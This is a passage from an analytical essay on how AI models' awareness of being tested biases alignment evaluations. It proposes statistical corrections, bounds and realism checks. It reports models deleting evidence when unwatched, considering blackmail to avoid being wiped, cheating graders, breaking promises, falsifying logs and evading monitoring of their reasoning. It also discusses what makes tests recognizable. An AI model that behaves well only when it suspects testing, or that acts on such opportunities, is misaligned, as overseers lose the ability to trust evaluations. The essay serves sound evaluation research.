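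One honeypot suggests that awareness of being tested can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it. The model plays an assistant that has been leaking company techniques, and it gets a chance to delete the evidence while nobody is logging its actions. The unaltered model refused at length without mentioning a test. After the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

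Using 8–9% as a corrected deployment rate would be a mistake. The researchers chose the suppression strength that produced the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, and they did not measure *c* before or after. Real users might see more misbehavior than this if suppression left the model half convinced that it was in a test, or less if suppression also impaired its reasoning. The results support the claim that m(c) falls as *c* rises on the honeypots, but they provide little evidence about the value of m(c) at any particular *c*.

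Steering, which adds to or subtracts from a model's activations, may only partly change what the model believes. Donnelly and colleagues tried both steering and prompting on their model that marks its answers with a section sign when it believes it is being evaluated. A sentence in the system prompt changed how often the sign appeared more effectively than any of their steering methods did.

### What a random direction can rule out

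Steering a language model's activations strongly enough in any direction will impair the model. An impaired model might delete files because it can no longer follow its task, and a tester could mistake this for a hidden tendency that appears when the model no longer suspects it is being tested.

Random-direction controls address this possibility. Researchers push the model equally hard along directions they have no reason to connect with testing. If these directions produce as much misbehavior, the force of the push explains it. Anthropic ran this control on the honeypots with ten random features from the same autoencoder. The random features reduced verbalized awareness less than the chosen directions did and caused no misbehavior.

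Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the ten chosen features, but the four directions from prompt pairs varied in length, so the random features are a less closely matched control for those four.

Comparison with a random direction also cannot show that the chosen direction changes only the model's belief about testing. Anthropic says its directions might combine awareness with something like ethical behavior, but considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct. Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature might also reduce ordinary wariness, making the model less alert to suspicious requests from real users. Anthropic's automated audits give this some support. When the researchers suppressed that feature during 50 audits, the extra misbehavior consisted of going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and the model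 did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. A less wary model would behave the same way even if its *c* had not changed.

An ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, tries to separate these effects. The researchers fine-tuned a model to act differently in evaluations, then split the usual direction from deployment to evaluation into a part that represents the situation and a part that represents the choice of action. This distinction matters for m(c) because pushing on the action part changes behavior without going through belief. Pushing on the situation part alone produced more evaluation-style behavior without a proportional rise in verbalized awareness, as one would expect if belief can affect action without being verbalized.

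The same researchers tested nine steering directions on Kimi K2.5. They had copied four from Anthropic's system cards. Of those four, only the contrast between fiction and reality still worked, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness. Their new direction could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm at every strength they tried. If harm depended only on awareness and steadily rose or fell with it, raising and lowering awareness should have had opposite effects on harm. The researchers infer that their direction captures the verbalizing of awareness. That may be right, but something other than *c* must also have affected harm, unless the unsteered model happened to be exactly at a peak of m(c).

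A direction that passes a random-direction control in one model may fail or do something else in another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues also weakened evaluation-aware behavior by altering activations, but they had trained the behavior into the model themselves and knew what to look for.

### Editing the model's written reasoning

The released o3 occasionally wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. In their 2025 anti-scheming study, OpenAI and Apollo edited that reasoning to find out whether such remarks affected what the model did next. Hobbhahn reported more covert behavior when the reasoning showed no awareness of the test and less when it did. OpenAI says that stated awareness causally influences the misbehavior rate.

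Editing a model's written remarks about being evaluated is a better test than comparing runs that happen to contain such remarks with runs that don't, because the researchers choose where the remarks go. It also doesn't require guessing which activations represent what. But the edit changes what the model has written and may not change what it believes, because the clues that made it suspicious are still in the prompt. In the experiments with type hints, for example, a model kept about half of its test-specific behavior after researchers removed every mention of evaluation.

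Writing down a suspicion of being tested may also affect a model's behavior in a way that silently holding it does not. Once a model has written that a scenario looks like an alignment test, that mention of alignment can influence the rest of its response, because each later word depends on the text so far. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports evidence of this from its fine-tuned model, in which verbalization reinforced the change in behavior. Anthropic could not separate the effect of verbalizing from the effect of the underlying belief in its audits. Runs with less verbalized awareness tended to contain more concerning behavior, which would happen whether the belief caused both the remarks and the better behavior or the remarks themselves improved the behavior.

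The two cases affect the correction differently. If the remark itself changes the model's behavior, runs with the same *c* will misbehave at different rates depending on whether the model voiced its suspicion, and m(c) is an average over both kinds of run. That average will change if the model reasons aloud in a different proportion of runs in deployment.

### One added line in the prompt

The simplest intervention only requires editing the prompt. In a tentative test by peralice in November 2026, adding one line about benchmarking cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

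The line had little effect on Fable 5.1, but this does not mean that its m(c) is flat. The model may already have been sure it was being tested, or it may have ignored the line. A cue reveals the effect of belief only if it changes the belief, and peralice's figures are cheating rates, not credences, so they don't show whether the belief changed. The same doubt applies to Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling agents outright about an evaluation made no significant difference.

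The effect of a cue depends on its wording. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated, the section sign almost disappeared, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. The researchers point out that a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time, so it could accept the statement about deployment and still take the prompt for a test.

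Capable models may also disbelieve what they read. In one transcript from OpenAI and Apollo's work on graders, a model read a stated grader preference, decided it was a trap, and did the opposite. In another, GPT-5.5 recognized that a choice between the grader's wishes and the user's was a test. A sentence insisting that the situation is real could raise *c* in such models.

### Training two copies on opposite beliefs

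Because of this distrust, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used training to change a model's beliefs about the grader, the process that scores a model's output in training, testing or use. Their post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examines how far a model does what it thinks the grader rewards when its users or developers want something else.

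They started with two copies of the same model and thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. The documents for one copy described a world in which the grader prefers some feature *f* and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The documents for the other copy swapped the preferences. All of them described what the authorities want and left out how AI models respond, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt, and computed:

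grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other authority prefers it

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the experiments set the grader against a second authority. In early trials, each document described only one authority, and models shifted by about the same amount whichever one it described. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favor it too.

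The researchers checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They had trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model's gaps favored the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

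In one test of honesty, a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it cannot finish its task without it. The researchers tested versions of o3 from capabilities training, before any safety training, with about 300 runs per condition. The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The post reports that the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version in the log falsification test.

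The early version also shows why a second copy is necessary. Both copies broke their promises much less often than the version had before this training, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. If the researchers had trained only the copy that learned the grader rewards finishing the task, they would have seen broken promises fall and might have drawn the opposite conclusion. Comparing the copies cancels the side effects they share, much as a random-direction control does for steering, but only in the difference between the two rates. Neither rate alone describes the model as it was before the extra training.

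These experiments changed the believed objective and were not meant to change *c*. If the two copies of the late version were about equally suspicious of a test, a tester who sorted runs by credence would put both copies' runs in one group, even though their misbehavior rates were 9% and 87%.

Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method on other tendencies that are hard to measure when models are aware of being tested. To apply it to *c*, a tester might teach one copy of the model that a certain kind of job comes only from benchmarks and the other that it comes only from paying customers. The tester would have to check that each copy recalls its belief during the job, since in some of the coding tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned.

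### One model's curve does not fit the next

The experiments give strong reasons not to estimate m(c) once, on a thoroughly studied model, and reuse it for later releases, though doing so would save testers a lot of work. The benchmarking line cut Fable 5.1's cheating by 7% relative to its starting rate. A tester who assumed the same proportional response in Fable 5.2 would have predicted a fall from 34% to about 32%, but the actual rate was 7%.

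That comparison does not show whether the curve differs between the two versions or the line moved their credences by different amounts. Tests of other models suggest that curves differ between versions. The early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to suppression than the final one on the same prompts. After receiving the same kind of documents, the two versions of o3 had gaps in promise-breaking of 16 and 78 points.

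How often a model shows awareness of being tested is a poor guide to how much that awareness affects its behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessors, but only modest effects on behavior so far. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's system card, notes that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's audits, awareness shaped substantive choices only moderately more often in Mythos 5.2 than in Mythos 5.1. Nobody could have inferred from this that one sentence would matter so much more.

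The curve also varies between tasks. Suppression led to some misbehavior in Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypots but none on the financial crimes test. For Qwen3-32B on the FORTRESS prompts, suspicion of a capability test was associated with more compliance, so the curve may slope the other way. A tester who needs m(c) has to estimate it for the model about to be released, on the relevant kind of task.

### Estimating the slope with randomized cues

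Prompt cues could supply such an estimate. For each run, testers toss a coin to decide whether the prompt contains a hint of testing. The runs with the hint and the runs without it then contain the same mix of tasks and temptations, apart from chance. The slope of m(c) is the difference in behavior divided by the difference in belief:

slope = (misbehavior rate with cue − rate without) / (average *c* with cue − average *c* without)

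Economists call such a cue an instrumental variable. In the example of crude and subtle temptations, the model would misbehave in about 6% of runs with or without the cue, so the estimated slope would correctly be zero.

If m(c) is curved, the formula gives an average slope. Let g(c) be the share of runs that the cue carries past credence *c*, for instance from 0.4 to 0.7 when *c* is 0.5. If the cue never lowers credence, the estimate is:

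slope = ∫ m′(c) g(c) dc / ∫ g(c) dc

Here m′(c) is the slope at *c*, so the estimate describes only the part of the curve across which the cue moves the model's credence.

Testers still need to measure *c*, but only its average in each half of the experiment. The model discussed earlier misbehaves in 12% of runs it believes are real and 1% of runs it believes are tests, so the true slope is −11 points. A cue that raises the share of test-believing runs from 60% to 90% would lower misbehavior from 5.4% to 2.1%, and dividing that change of −3.3 points by 0.3 gives −11. With the imperfect labels from the earlier example, which catch 80% of real-believing runs and wrongly call 10% of the others "real", the share labeled "test" would rise only from 62% to 83%, and the estimated slope would be −15.7. This error is fairly mild compared with the error in stratification, where the same labels gave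 a gap of 3.2 points instead of 11. Random variation is a larger problem, because with 1,000 runs in each half, the 95% interval around −11 would extend about 5.5 points either way.

The estimate is nearly useless without any measure of *c*. If the benchmarking line raised Fable 5.2's average credence from 0.3 to 0.9, linear extrapolation from the two cheating rates would give a rate of 47.5% at zero credence. If the line instead raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, the same cheating rates would give 88%.

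The formula also assumes that the cue affects misbehavior only by changing test credence, which randomization cannot guarantee. This assumption probably fails for peralice's line, which identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior and so hinted at what the test was checking as well as that there was a test. The line may also work as a plain reminder to behave. If 20 of the 27 points came from such effects, the formula would make the slope almost four times too steep. Side effects distort the slope more when the cue is weak. If a cue moves average credence by 0.1, a side effect of only 2 points produces an error of 20 points in the slope.

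A cue that changes the stakes fails for a similar reason. OpenAI told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Over the course of training, o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version. So the incentive to underperform affected how much the model wrote about being evaluated, and it could also affect behavior directly.

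Testers can look for signs that a cue affects behavior other than through *c*, though they cannot prove that it acts only through *c*. They can add the cue to tests that the model already recognizes, like the sabotage prompts on which Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness every time. If *c* is already near 1, the cue can hardly raise it, so any change in behavior must come from something else. Testers can also replace the cue with a line of similar length and tone that mentions a project on agent behavior instead of a benchmark. A third check is to compare several unrelated cues, which should all give the same slope if each acts only through *c* and moves it over the same range.

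Most published cues make a model more suspicious. Cues that reduce suspicion would be more useful, because the correction depends on how the model behaves between the level of suspicion found in tests and the lower level expected in deployment. For example, testers could give half the runs a realistic file system and the other half the artificial one they normally use. This would leave the temptation unchanged and produce more of the low-credence runs that stratification lacks.

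Such a change may not move *c* very far. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the surroundings were. Making the task more plausible usually means changing the temptation itself, so the cue no longer affects behavior only through test credence.

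## Whether unsuspecting test runs represent real use

The correction relies mostly on the few test runs in which the model did not suspect a test, and it assumes that those runs have the same misbehavior rate as real use at the same credence. Hsu and Arnesen's study, which OpenAI published on 3 November 2026, offers a way to check this assumption by comparing one kind of decision in a safety test and in real work.

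### Respecting warnings in a test and in Codex

Hsu and Arnesen studied agents that encounter a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. For example, an agent clearing out old files might find a note saying that nobody should delete a certain folder. Hsu and Arnesen define the eval-production behavior gap as the difference between a model's performance on a test and its performance on production decisions that depend on a comparable distinction.

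The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the production decisions came from anonymized Codex logs. According to Infobae, all six models succeeded less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A tester who used the test results as forecasts would have overestimated every model's misbehavior in production.

The models also voiced awareness far more often in the test (57.0% to 83.7% of cases) than in production (4.6% to 23.5%). At first sight, this is the problem the correction is meant to solve.

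Success in the test depended heavily on what a model thought the test was about. A model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a file, and a model should ignore such instructions. A warning in a file also tells the model what to do. A model that mistakes the warning for an attack planted to test it will presumably ignore it, and so fail the actual test, which is whether it heeds the warning.

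These success rates could mislead if some warnings were clearer than others, because a clear warning might help a model both guess the objective and behave well. To check this, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions.

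The intervention is good evidence that what an agent is told about a test's purpose affects its behavior. It is weaker evidence about belief, because telling an agent that a test checks respect for warnings is close to telling it to respect them. Stating the correct objective might also bring the test success rate closer to the production rate, but that would not make the test more representative, because nobody gives Codex this hint in real work.

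Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test cases and real cases is approximate and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. The approximate match matters a good deal here because if the warnings in real projects were easier to respect, perhaps because the agent could finish its job without going against them, production success would be higher even if the models had never suspected they were being tested.

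OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in production, so the test was still informative about which models were better. But a test can rank models correctly and still poorly predict how often any of them misbehaves.

### Could reweighting have closed the gap?

Suppose testers had sorted the test runs by whether the model voiced awareness, then reweighted the two groups to match production. The estimated success rate would have changed by:

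(share aware in test − share aware in production) × (success when unaware − success when aware)

The first bracket is between 33.5 points (57.0 − 23.5) and 79.1 points (83.7 − 4.6), depending on which rates belong to the same model. The unaware runs would have to succeed 13 to 30 points more often than the aware ones to close a gap of 10.2 points, and at least 47 points more often to close a gap of 37.4 points. If the first bracket were only 33.5 points, even a 100-point difference would not close the larger gap.

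If awareness itself caused a difference that large, announcing the evaluation should have lowered success. Every model voiced no awareness in at least 16.3% of its test runs. If the announcement had made all of those runs behave like the aware ones, success would have fallen by at least a fifth of the gap, or about 2 points for the smallest gap and 8 for the largest. An experiment could easily miss a 2-point fall, but an 8-point fall would be harder to miss, depending on the number of runs.

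Testers should not expect weighting on awareness alone to close the gap between test results and real use. The weighting might still change the estimate, because unaware runs can differ from aware ones in the task or the wording of the warning, but that change could go in either direction.

A stratified estimate is an average of the group rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them whatever weights the testers choose. In the 1,000-run example, the corrected rate must be between 1% and 12%. If the model misbehaved in 20% of real uses, no assumption about how suspicious it is in deployment could have produced the right forecast.

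After release, testers can therefore check whether the production rate falls between the lowest and highest group rates, allowing for chance. They don't need to know how *c* is distributed in deployment to do this.

In the study of warnings, the two groups with known success rates are the runs with the correct objective (61.3%) and the runs in which the model suspected prompt injection (22.8%). A model with the overall test rate of 46.1% would have a production rate of 56.3% if its gap between test and production were the smallest of the six, and 83.5% if it were the largest. The first figure falls between the two groups' rates, but the second is well above both. Any gap larger than 15.2 points would put the production rate above both.

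This check is rough because 46.1% is an overall figure and individual models' rates must differ. A model that succeeded in 20% of test runs could have the largest gap and still reach only 57.4% in production, which is inside the range.

The runs in which the model named neither objective could also extend the range. If they made up 30% of the test and had a success rate of 83.5%, the other 70% would have to average about 30% for overall success to be 46.1%. Roughly four in five of those other runs would then have had the wrong objective. That seems a lot, but it isn't impossible, and Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often voiced incorrect objectives.

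If the production rate falls outside the range, we cannot tell from that which assumption failed. Labeling errors alone can cause this, as in the earlier example where the labeled groups had rates of 4.3% and 1.1% and the true deployment rate was 11.5%.

### What the model thinks the test is for

The behavior of Gemini, Google's model, also depends on what it believes the objective is. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes three public tests chosen because Gemini's behavior in them was striking. One, ODCV-Bench, contains 40 tasks that conflict with ethical considerations, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an audit when some of the data are missing. In another, the model has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, though it could open the file that contains the answer. In the third, the model learns that an employee is about to wipe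 it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

A judge read Gemini's full reasoning and rated, from 0 to 5, how far Gemini treated the scenario as something other than what it was presented as. Runs rated 2 or higher contained clear evidence of this. Gemini's rate of unethical behavior was only slightly lower in these runs than in all runs.

In the clear cases, Gemini's behavior varied widely with how it interpreted the scenario. It avoided unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a trap, took fewer than usual when it treated it as a safety evaluation, and took more than usual when it treated it as a puzzle to solve or a simulation to play along with. In one blackmail run, it reasoned that the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive made up a classic puzzle whose solution was blackmail.

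A correction based only on *c* would have changed these test results little, because the opposite effects roughly cancel. Google DeepMind concludes that alignment tests often fail to give even a one-sided bound on misbehavior in deployment. It also says it has no direct causal evidence that Gemini's interpretation of the scenario changed its behavior. Some runs fit no single category. In one, Gemini called the task a classic test of AI ethics, manipulated the data anyway and called the puzzle clever.

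The same ambiguity affects the 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice, because Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, as cheema objects. If some of those transcripts resemble Gemini's puzzles and others resemble its traps, the raw misbehavior rate could be too high, too low or about right.

A model may also behave differently when it expects to be graded, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on how training on one task affects behavior on others, describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This model was no worse than the ordinary one on alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example,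 it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader.

For a model like that, test runs without a grader would be reassuring. They would represent ordinary conversation quite well, but they might not represent programming work, because many real projects have automated checks that new code must pass. The model might treat these checks as a grader even when it is sure that the project is real. Its *c* would then be low in both settings, but its behavior would differ.

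The believed objective may matter less in production, where suspicion is less common. In the Codex cases, at most 23.5% of runs contained voiced awareness. If all those runs had the wrong objective instead of the right one, overall success would change by 0.235 × 38.5, or about 9 points. For a model that voiced awareness in only 4.6% of cases, the change would be less than 2 points. Any further effect would have to come from runs in which the model voiced no suspicion.

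### How runs end up in the low-credence group

Whether a run has a low *c* depends on how the model reacts to the scenario, not on the testers' choice, so the low-*c* runs will tend to be an odd selection.

The scenarios that a model doesn't recognize as tests will mostly be those in which it has little reason to misbehave. Google DeepMind's researchers found it very hard to get models to do anything surprising or concerning without drama or some other unnatural element in the scenario, and a model is likely to recognize dramatic scenarios as tests. The format of the test probably matters too. Ivanov, a researcher who designs realistic alignment tests, finds chat tests much easier to make realistic than agentic ones, and text-based agent tasks easier than those that involve using the internet or navigating a screen. An unsuspecting run is therefore more likely to be a short chat than a long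 job with dangerous tools.

An opportunity to misbehave can itself make a model suspect a test. For example, an agent that finds an unprotected password may wonder whether it was planted. If the agent never opens the file, it has neither this reason for suspicion nor a chance to steal the password. The low-credence group will then contain many runs in which the model behaved well because it never noticed the opportunity to misbehave.

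Long reasoning also gives a model more chances to mention a test. If each paragraph had an independent 1% chance of mentioning one, a run of 10 paragraphs would do so about 10% of the time and a run of 100 paragraphs about 63% of the time. Testers who assume low credence whenever a model doesn't mention a test will therefore collect mostly short runs, even if the model was equally suspicious in all of them. Longer runs may involve harder conflicts, so short runs could have a quite different misbehavior rate.

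To see how much the mix of scenarios can matter, suppose that when a model doesn't suspect a test, it misbehaves in 2% of ordinary contexts and 20% of tempting ones. Testers write 800 tempting scenarios and 200 ordinary ones. The model believes that 2.5% of the tempting scenarios and 90% of the ordinary ones are real, so the low-credence group contains 20 tempting runs and 180 ordinary ones. Tempting scenarios make up 80% of the test set but only 10% of the group that is supposed to represent real use.

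The group's misbehavior rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. Its accuracy as a forecast depends on how common temptations are in deployment. In everyday chat, perhaps one context in 200 is tempting, and an unsuspecting model would misbehave 2.1% of the time. For an agent whose work constantly runs into access restrictions, six contexts in ten might be tempting, and the rate would be 12.8%.

The 3.8% is therefore almost twice the true rate for the chat product and less than a third of the true rate for the agent. Better measurement of *c* would not help, because every run in the group has the correct credence. A better estimate of how *c* is distributed in deployment would not help either, because the model does not suspect a test in either product, so the correction would give both the same 3.8%.

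### A belief that forms partway through a run

In a long task, a model's suspicion depends on what it has done as well as on the scenario. An agent that searches a file system thoroughly is more likely to find both an opportunity to cheat and a sign that the files are fake. Ivanov suggests that a model might even search more than its task requires to find out whether it is being tested.

This can bias the correction even if suspicion has no effect on behavior. Suppose that in half of 1,000 test runs, the model searches the files and finds a chance to cheat. It cheats in 20% of those runs, whether or not it suspects a test. In the other half, it doesn't search, so it never cheats. The model is suspicious in 90% of the runs where it searches, because the files are fake, and in 10% of the others.

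| Belief at the end of the search | Runs with a search | Runs without one | All runs | Runs with cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Suspicious | 450 | 50 | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

In deployment the files are real, so the model becomes suspicious in only 5% of runs, whether or not it searches. It still searches in half of all runs and cheats in 20% of those, so its cheating rate in deployment is 10%. The raw test rate is also 10%, so it predicts deployment correctly. A tester who stratified by belief would instead compute 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 18%, or 2.8%, which is too low by a factor of more than three.

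The error arises because low credence reflects different behavior in the two settings. In the test, a model that suspects nothing has usually not searched, and without searching it cannot cheat, whereas in deployment a model may search everything and still suspect nothing. Sorting the runs by suspicion therefore also sorts them by the model's earlier choices. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, where the treatment is being in the test environment.

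Estimating *c* just before the model cheats, as recommended earlier, does not remove this bias, because the search has already happened by then. Estimating *c* before the first action would remove the bias but would miss any later suspicion that affects behavior.

Testers can get a better forecast by first estimating how often the model reaches an opportunity to misbehave, then comparing levels of suspicion only among the runs that reached one. In the example, the model cheats in 20% of those runs at both levels of suspicion. Multiplying by the 50% of runs that reach an opportunity gives the correct forecast of 10%. This method requires testers to define what counts as reaching an opportunity, and the share of runs that reach one may differ between tests and deployment.

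### Grouping by context and believed objective

The obvious remedy is to group runs by kind of context and believed objective as well as by level of credence. In the example above, this would give unsuspecting runs a rate of 20% in tempting contexts and 2% in ordinary ones, and the testers could weight the two rates by how often they expected each context to occur in a given product.

The testers would have little data on how often the model misbehaves when it is tempted and doesn't suspect a test, which is the rate that matters most. Only 20 of the 1,000 runs were both tempting and unsuspecting, and at a rate of 20% the model would misbehave in about four of them. The 95% Wilson interval for four out of 20 is about 8% to 42%. For the agent that meets a temptation in six contexts out of ten, the forecast could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 26%, even if the testers knew everything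 else exactly. To get 100 tempting, unsuspecting runs, they would need to run 4,000 tempting scenarios.

Google DeepMind's data become sparse just as quickly when divided into groups. Its researchers collected 400 Gemini runs on ODCV-Bench, ten for each of the 40 environments. If those ten were split evenly among four views of the scenario and a group without clear signs of suspicion, each group would have two runs. Testers can combine environments to get larger groups, but each group then again mixes contexts with different levels of temptation.

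Measuring what a model believes a test is for is also harder than measuring whether it suspects a test. The Decoder reports that in Needham and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked a test's purpose from a list correctly 93% of the time when the prompt said that it was an evaluation and 84% of the time without that hint. With open-ended questions and no hint, it succeeded only about half the time. Asking a model to explain itself may not help much, because Ivanov finds that a model asked twice why a prompt looks like a test will cite completely different signs the second time.

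To estimate behavior in deployment, testers would need to know how often each combination of context, credence and objective occurs there. In most real work the model thinks it is doing a real job, so it has no belief about a test's objective. Adding the objective therefore improves the estimates only for suspicious runs, which are a small part of deployment. Adding the context is more useful, because a company can classify its real traffic by kind of task and level of temptation without guessing what the model believes.

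### Writing tests that the model takes for real

If too few tempting runs have a low *c*, testers can try to produce more by making the tests more realistic.

The simplest way to make a test less recognizable is to reword it. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* reports a preliminary experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote 290 competition mathematics problems as messages from a student who wanted homework help, with slang and typos but the same mathematics. The author then used Needham and colleagues' method to ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the messages came from an evaluation. Sonnet had generally recognized the original problems as tests, but it could barely distinguish the rewritten ones from ordinary conversations.

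The method suits mathematics because the question is the same whoever asks it, but in a safety test the situation itself is often suspicious. A reader of the experiment pointed out that most safety questions contain tensions that normal use lacks, and using slang will not remove them. The author also acknowledges that the method covers only single messages, and that models will learn to recognize rephrased tests if descriptions of the method end up in their training data.

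Ivanov's LURE tests are more ambitious because they aim to measure scheming. He says he made them indistinguishable from production data. That is encouraging, but it can only mean indistinguishable by the measure he used, and other attempts show how much the choice of measure matters. According to Ivanov, the safeguards against awareness in Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, reduce verbalized awareness quite well. But when he had models judge the same transcripts with questions like those of Needham and colleagues, they still recognized the tests. He thinks Petri's developers had optimized against what models say and missed what they recognize without saying so.

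The same thing can happen whenever testers use a detector to decide which scenarios to keep. Suppose a model takes 100 out of 1,000 scenarios for real. A detector passes 80 of those and wrongly passes 10% of the other 900, so the testers keep 170 scenarios, and the model takes 47% of them for real. The testers then rewrite the rejected scenarios until more of them pass. If the rewriting changes what the detector reacts to but not the model's beliefs, the detector might wrongly pass 40% of the 900. The testers would now have 440 scenarios, but the model would take only 18% of them for real.

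Testers can guard against a detector's mistakes by selecting scenarios with one detector and checking them with another not used in the selection, as Ivanov did with Petri's transcripts. This works only to the extent that the two detectors make different mistakes. If the model has a suspicion that neither detector can find, the scenario will pass both checks.

Even a perfect detector would not fix the mix of contexts. If the testers kept only the scenarios that the model took for real, they would keep 20 of the 800 tempting ones and 180 of the 200 ordinary ones, the same low-credence group as before. They would need to make the tempting scenarios more believable without making them less tempting. Google DeepMind's best examples start from surprising behavior that users have reported in real use. But most of the misbehavior its researchers could reproduce had a plausible innocent explanation,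 such as ambiguous instructions or well-intentioned poor judgment.

It is also unclear how much realism changes behavior. Ivanov built a highly realistic alignment benchmark and then made it less realistic, but the models behaved no differently. He notes that other researchers found an effect in a similar experiment. If behavior doesn't depend on realism in a given test, runs in which the model suspects a test are as informative as runs in which it doesn't, and testers can use all of them. But the models may have recognized even the more realistic version as a test, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about how they behave when they suspect nothing.

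Scenarios that convince one model may not convince a newer one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Testers who reuse scenarios on a more perceptive model may therefore find fewer unsuspecting runs and have more trouble identifying them.

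## What can be reported when the correction is not identified

In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. The deployment rate is not identified when the model suspects a test in every run, or when testers doubt that the runs in which it does not are similar to real use. More of the same tests would not fix this, but testers can still report a range whose width depends on their assumptions.

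### Bounds that assume nothing about the low-credence group

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which he called partial identification. An analyst first works out the range of values the data allow without further assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

In the 1,000-run example, the model misbehaved in 12% of low-credence runs, 4% of middle-credence runs and 1% of high-credence runs, and the testers assumed that these levels would make up 90%, 8% and 2% of deployment. Suppose the testers accept the middle and high rates but do not trust the 50 low-credence runs to represent real use. The middle and high groups contribute 0.08 × 4% + 0.02 × 1%, or 0.34 percentage points, to the deployment rate. Low-credence use adds nothing if the model never misbehaves there and 90 percentage points if it always does. The deployment rate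 therefore lies between 0.3% and 90.3%.

The width of this range equals the share of deployment that the testers cannot vouch for, so nobody could base a release decision on it.

Testers can lower the upper limit if they have other evidence about the model. Suppose the previous model misbehaved in 1% of comparable real uses, and the testers are confident that the new one is at most ten times as bad when it does not suspect a test. The upper limit then falls to 0.9 × 10% + 0.34%, or 9.3%. A tenfold allowance may be more than enough for ordinary chat failures, since lying about tools and calculator hacking each roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The previous model's record is much weaker evidence about a model that has learned to deceive its testers.

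### The direction of the effect decides the range

Suppose the testers also assume that misbehavior never rises with suspicion. The model must then misbehave at least as often at low credence as at middle credence, where its rate was 4%. The lower limit becomes 0.9 × 4% + 0.34%, or 3.9%, and the range is 3.9% to 90.3%. Apart from sampling error, the raw rate of 2.3% must then be too low, but the testers don't know by how much.

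If they assume instead that misbehavior never falls as credence rises, 4% becomes the upper limit on the misbehavior rate at low credence, and the range is 0.3% to 3.9%.

The two ranges meet only at 3.9%. That figure rests on ten bad runs out of 250, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 2% to 7%. A company that would release the model at 4% but not at 10% would find one assumption reassuring and the other alarming, even though the test results are the same.

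The example's data do not fit the reassuring assumption very well, because the model misbehaved four times as often at middle credence as at high credence. Testers could apply the assumption only to the step from low to middle credence, which would mean that misbehavior first rises with suspicion and then falls. A model might behave this way if it treated a scenario as a puzzle when mildly suspicious and looked for a trap when strongly suspicious.

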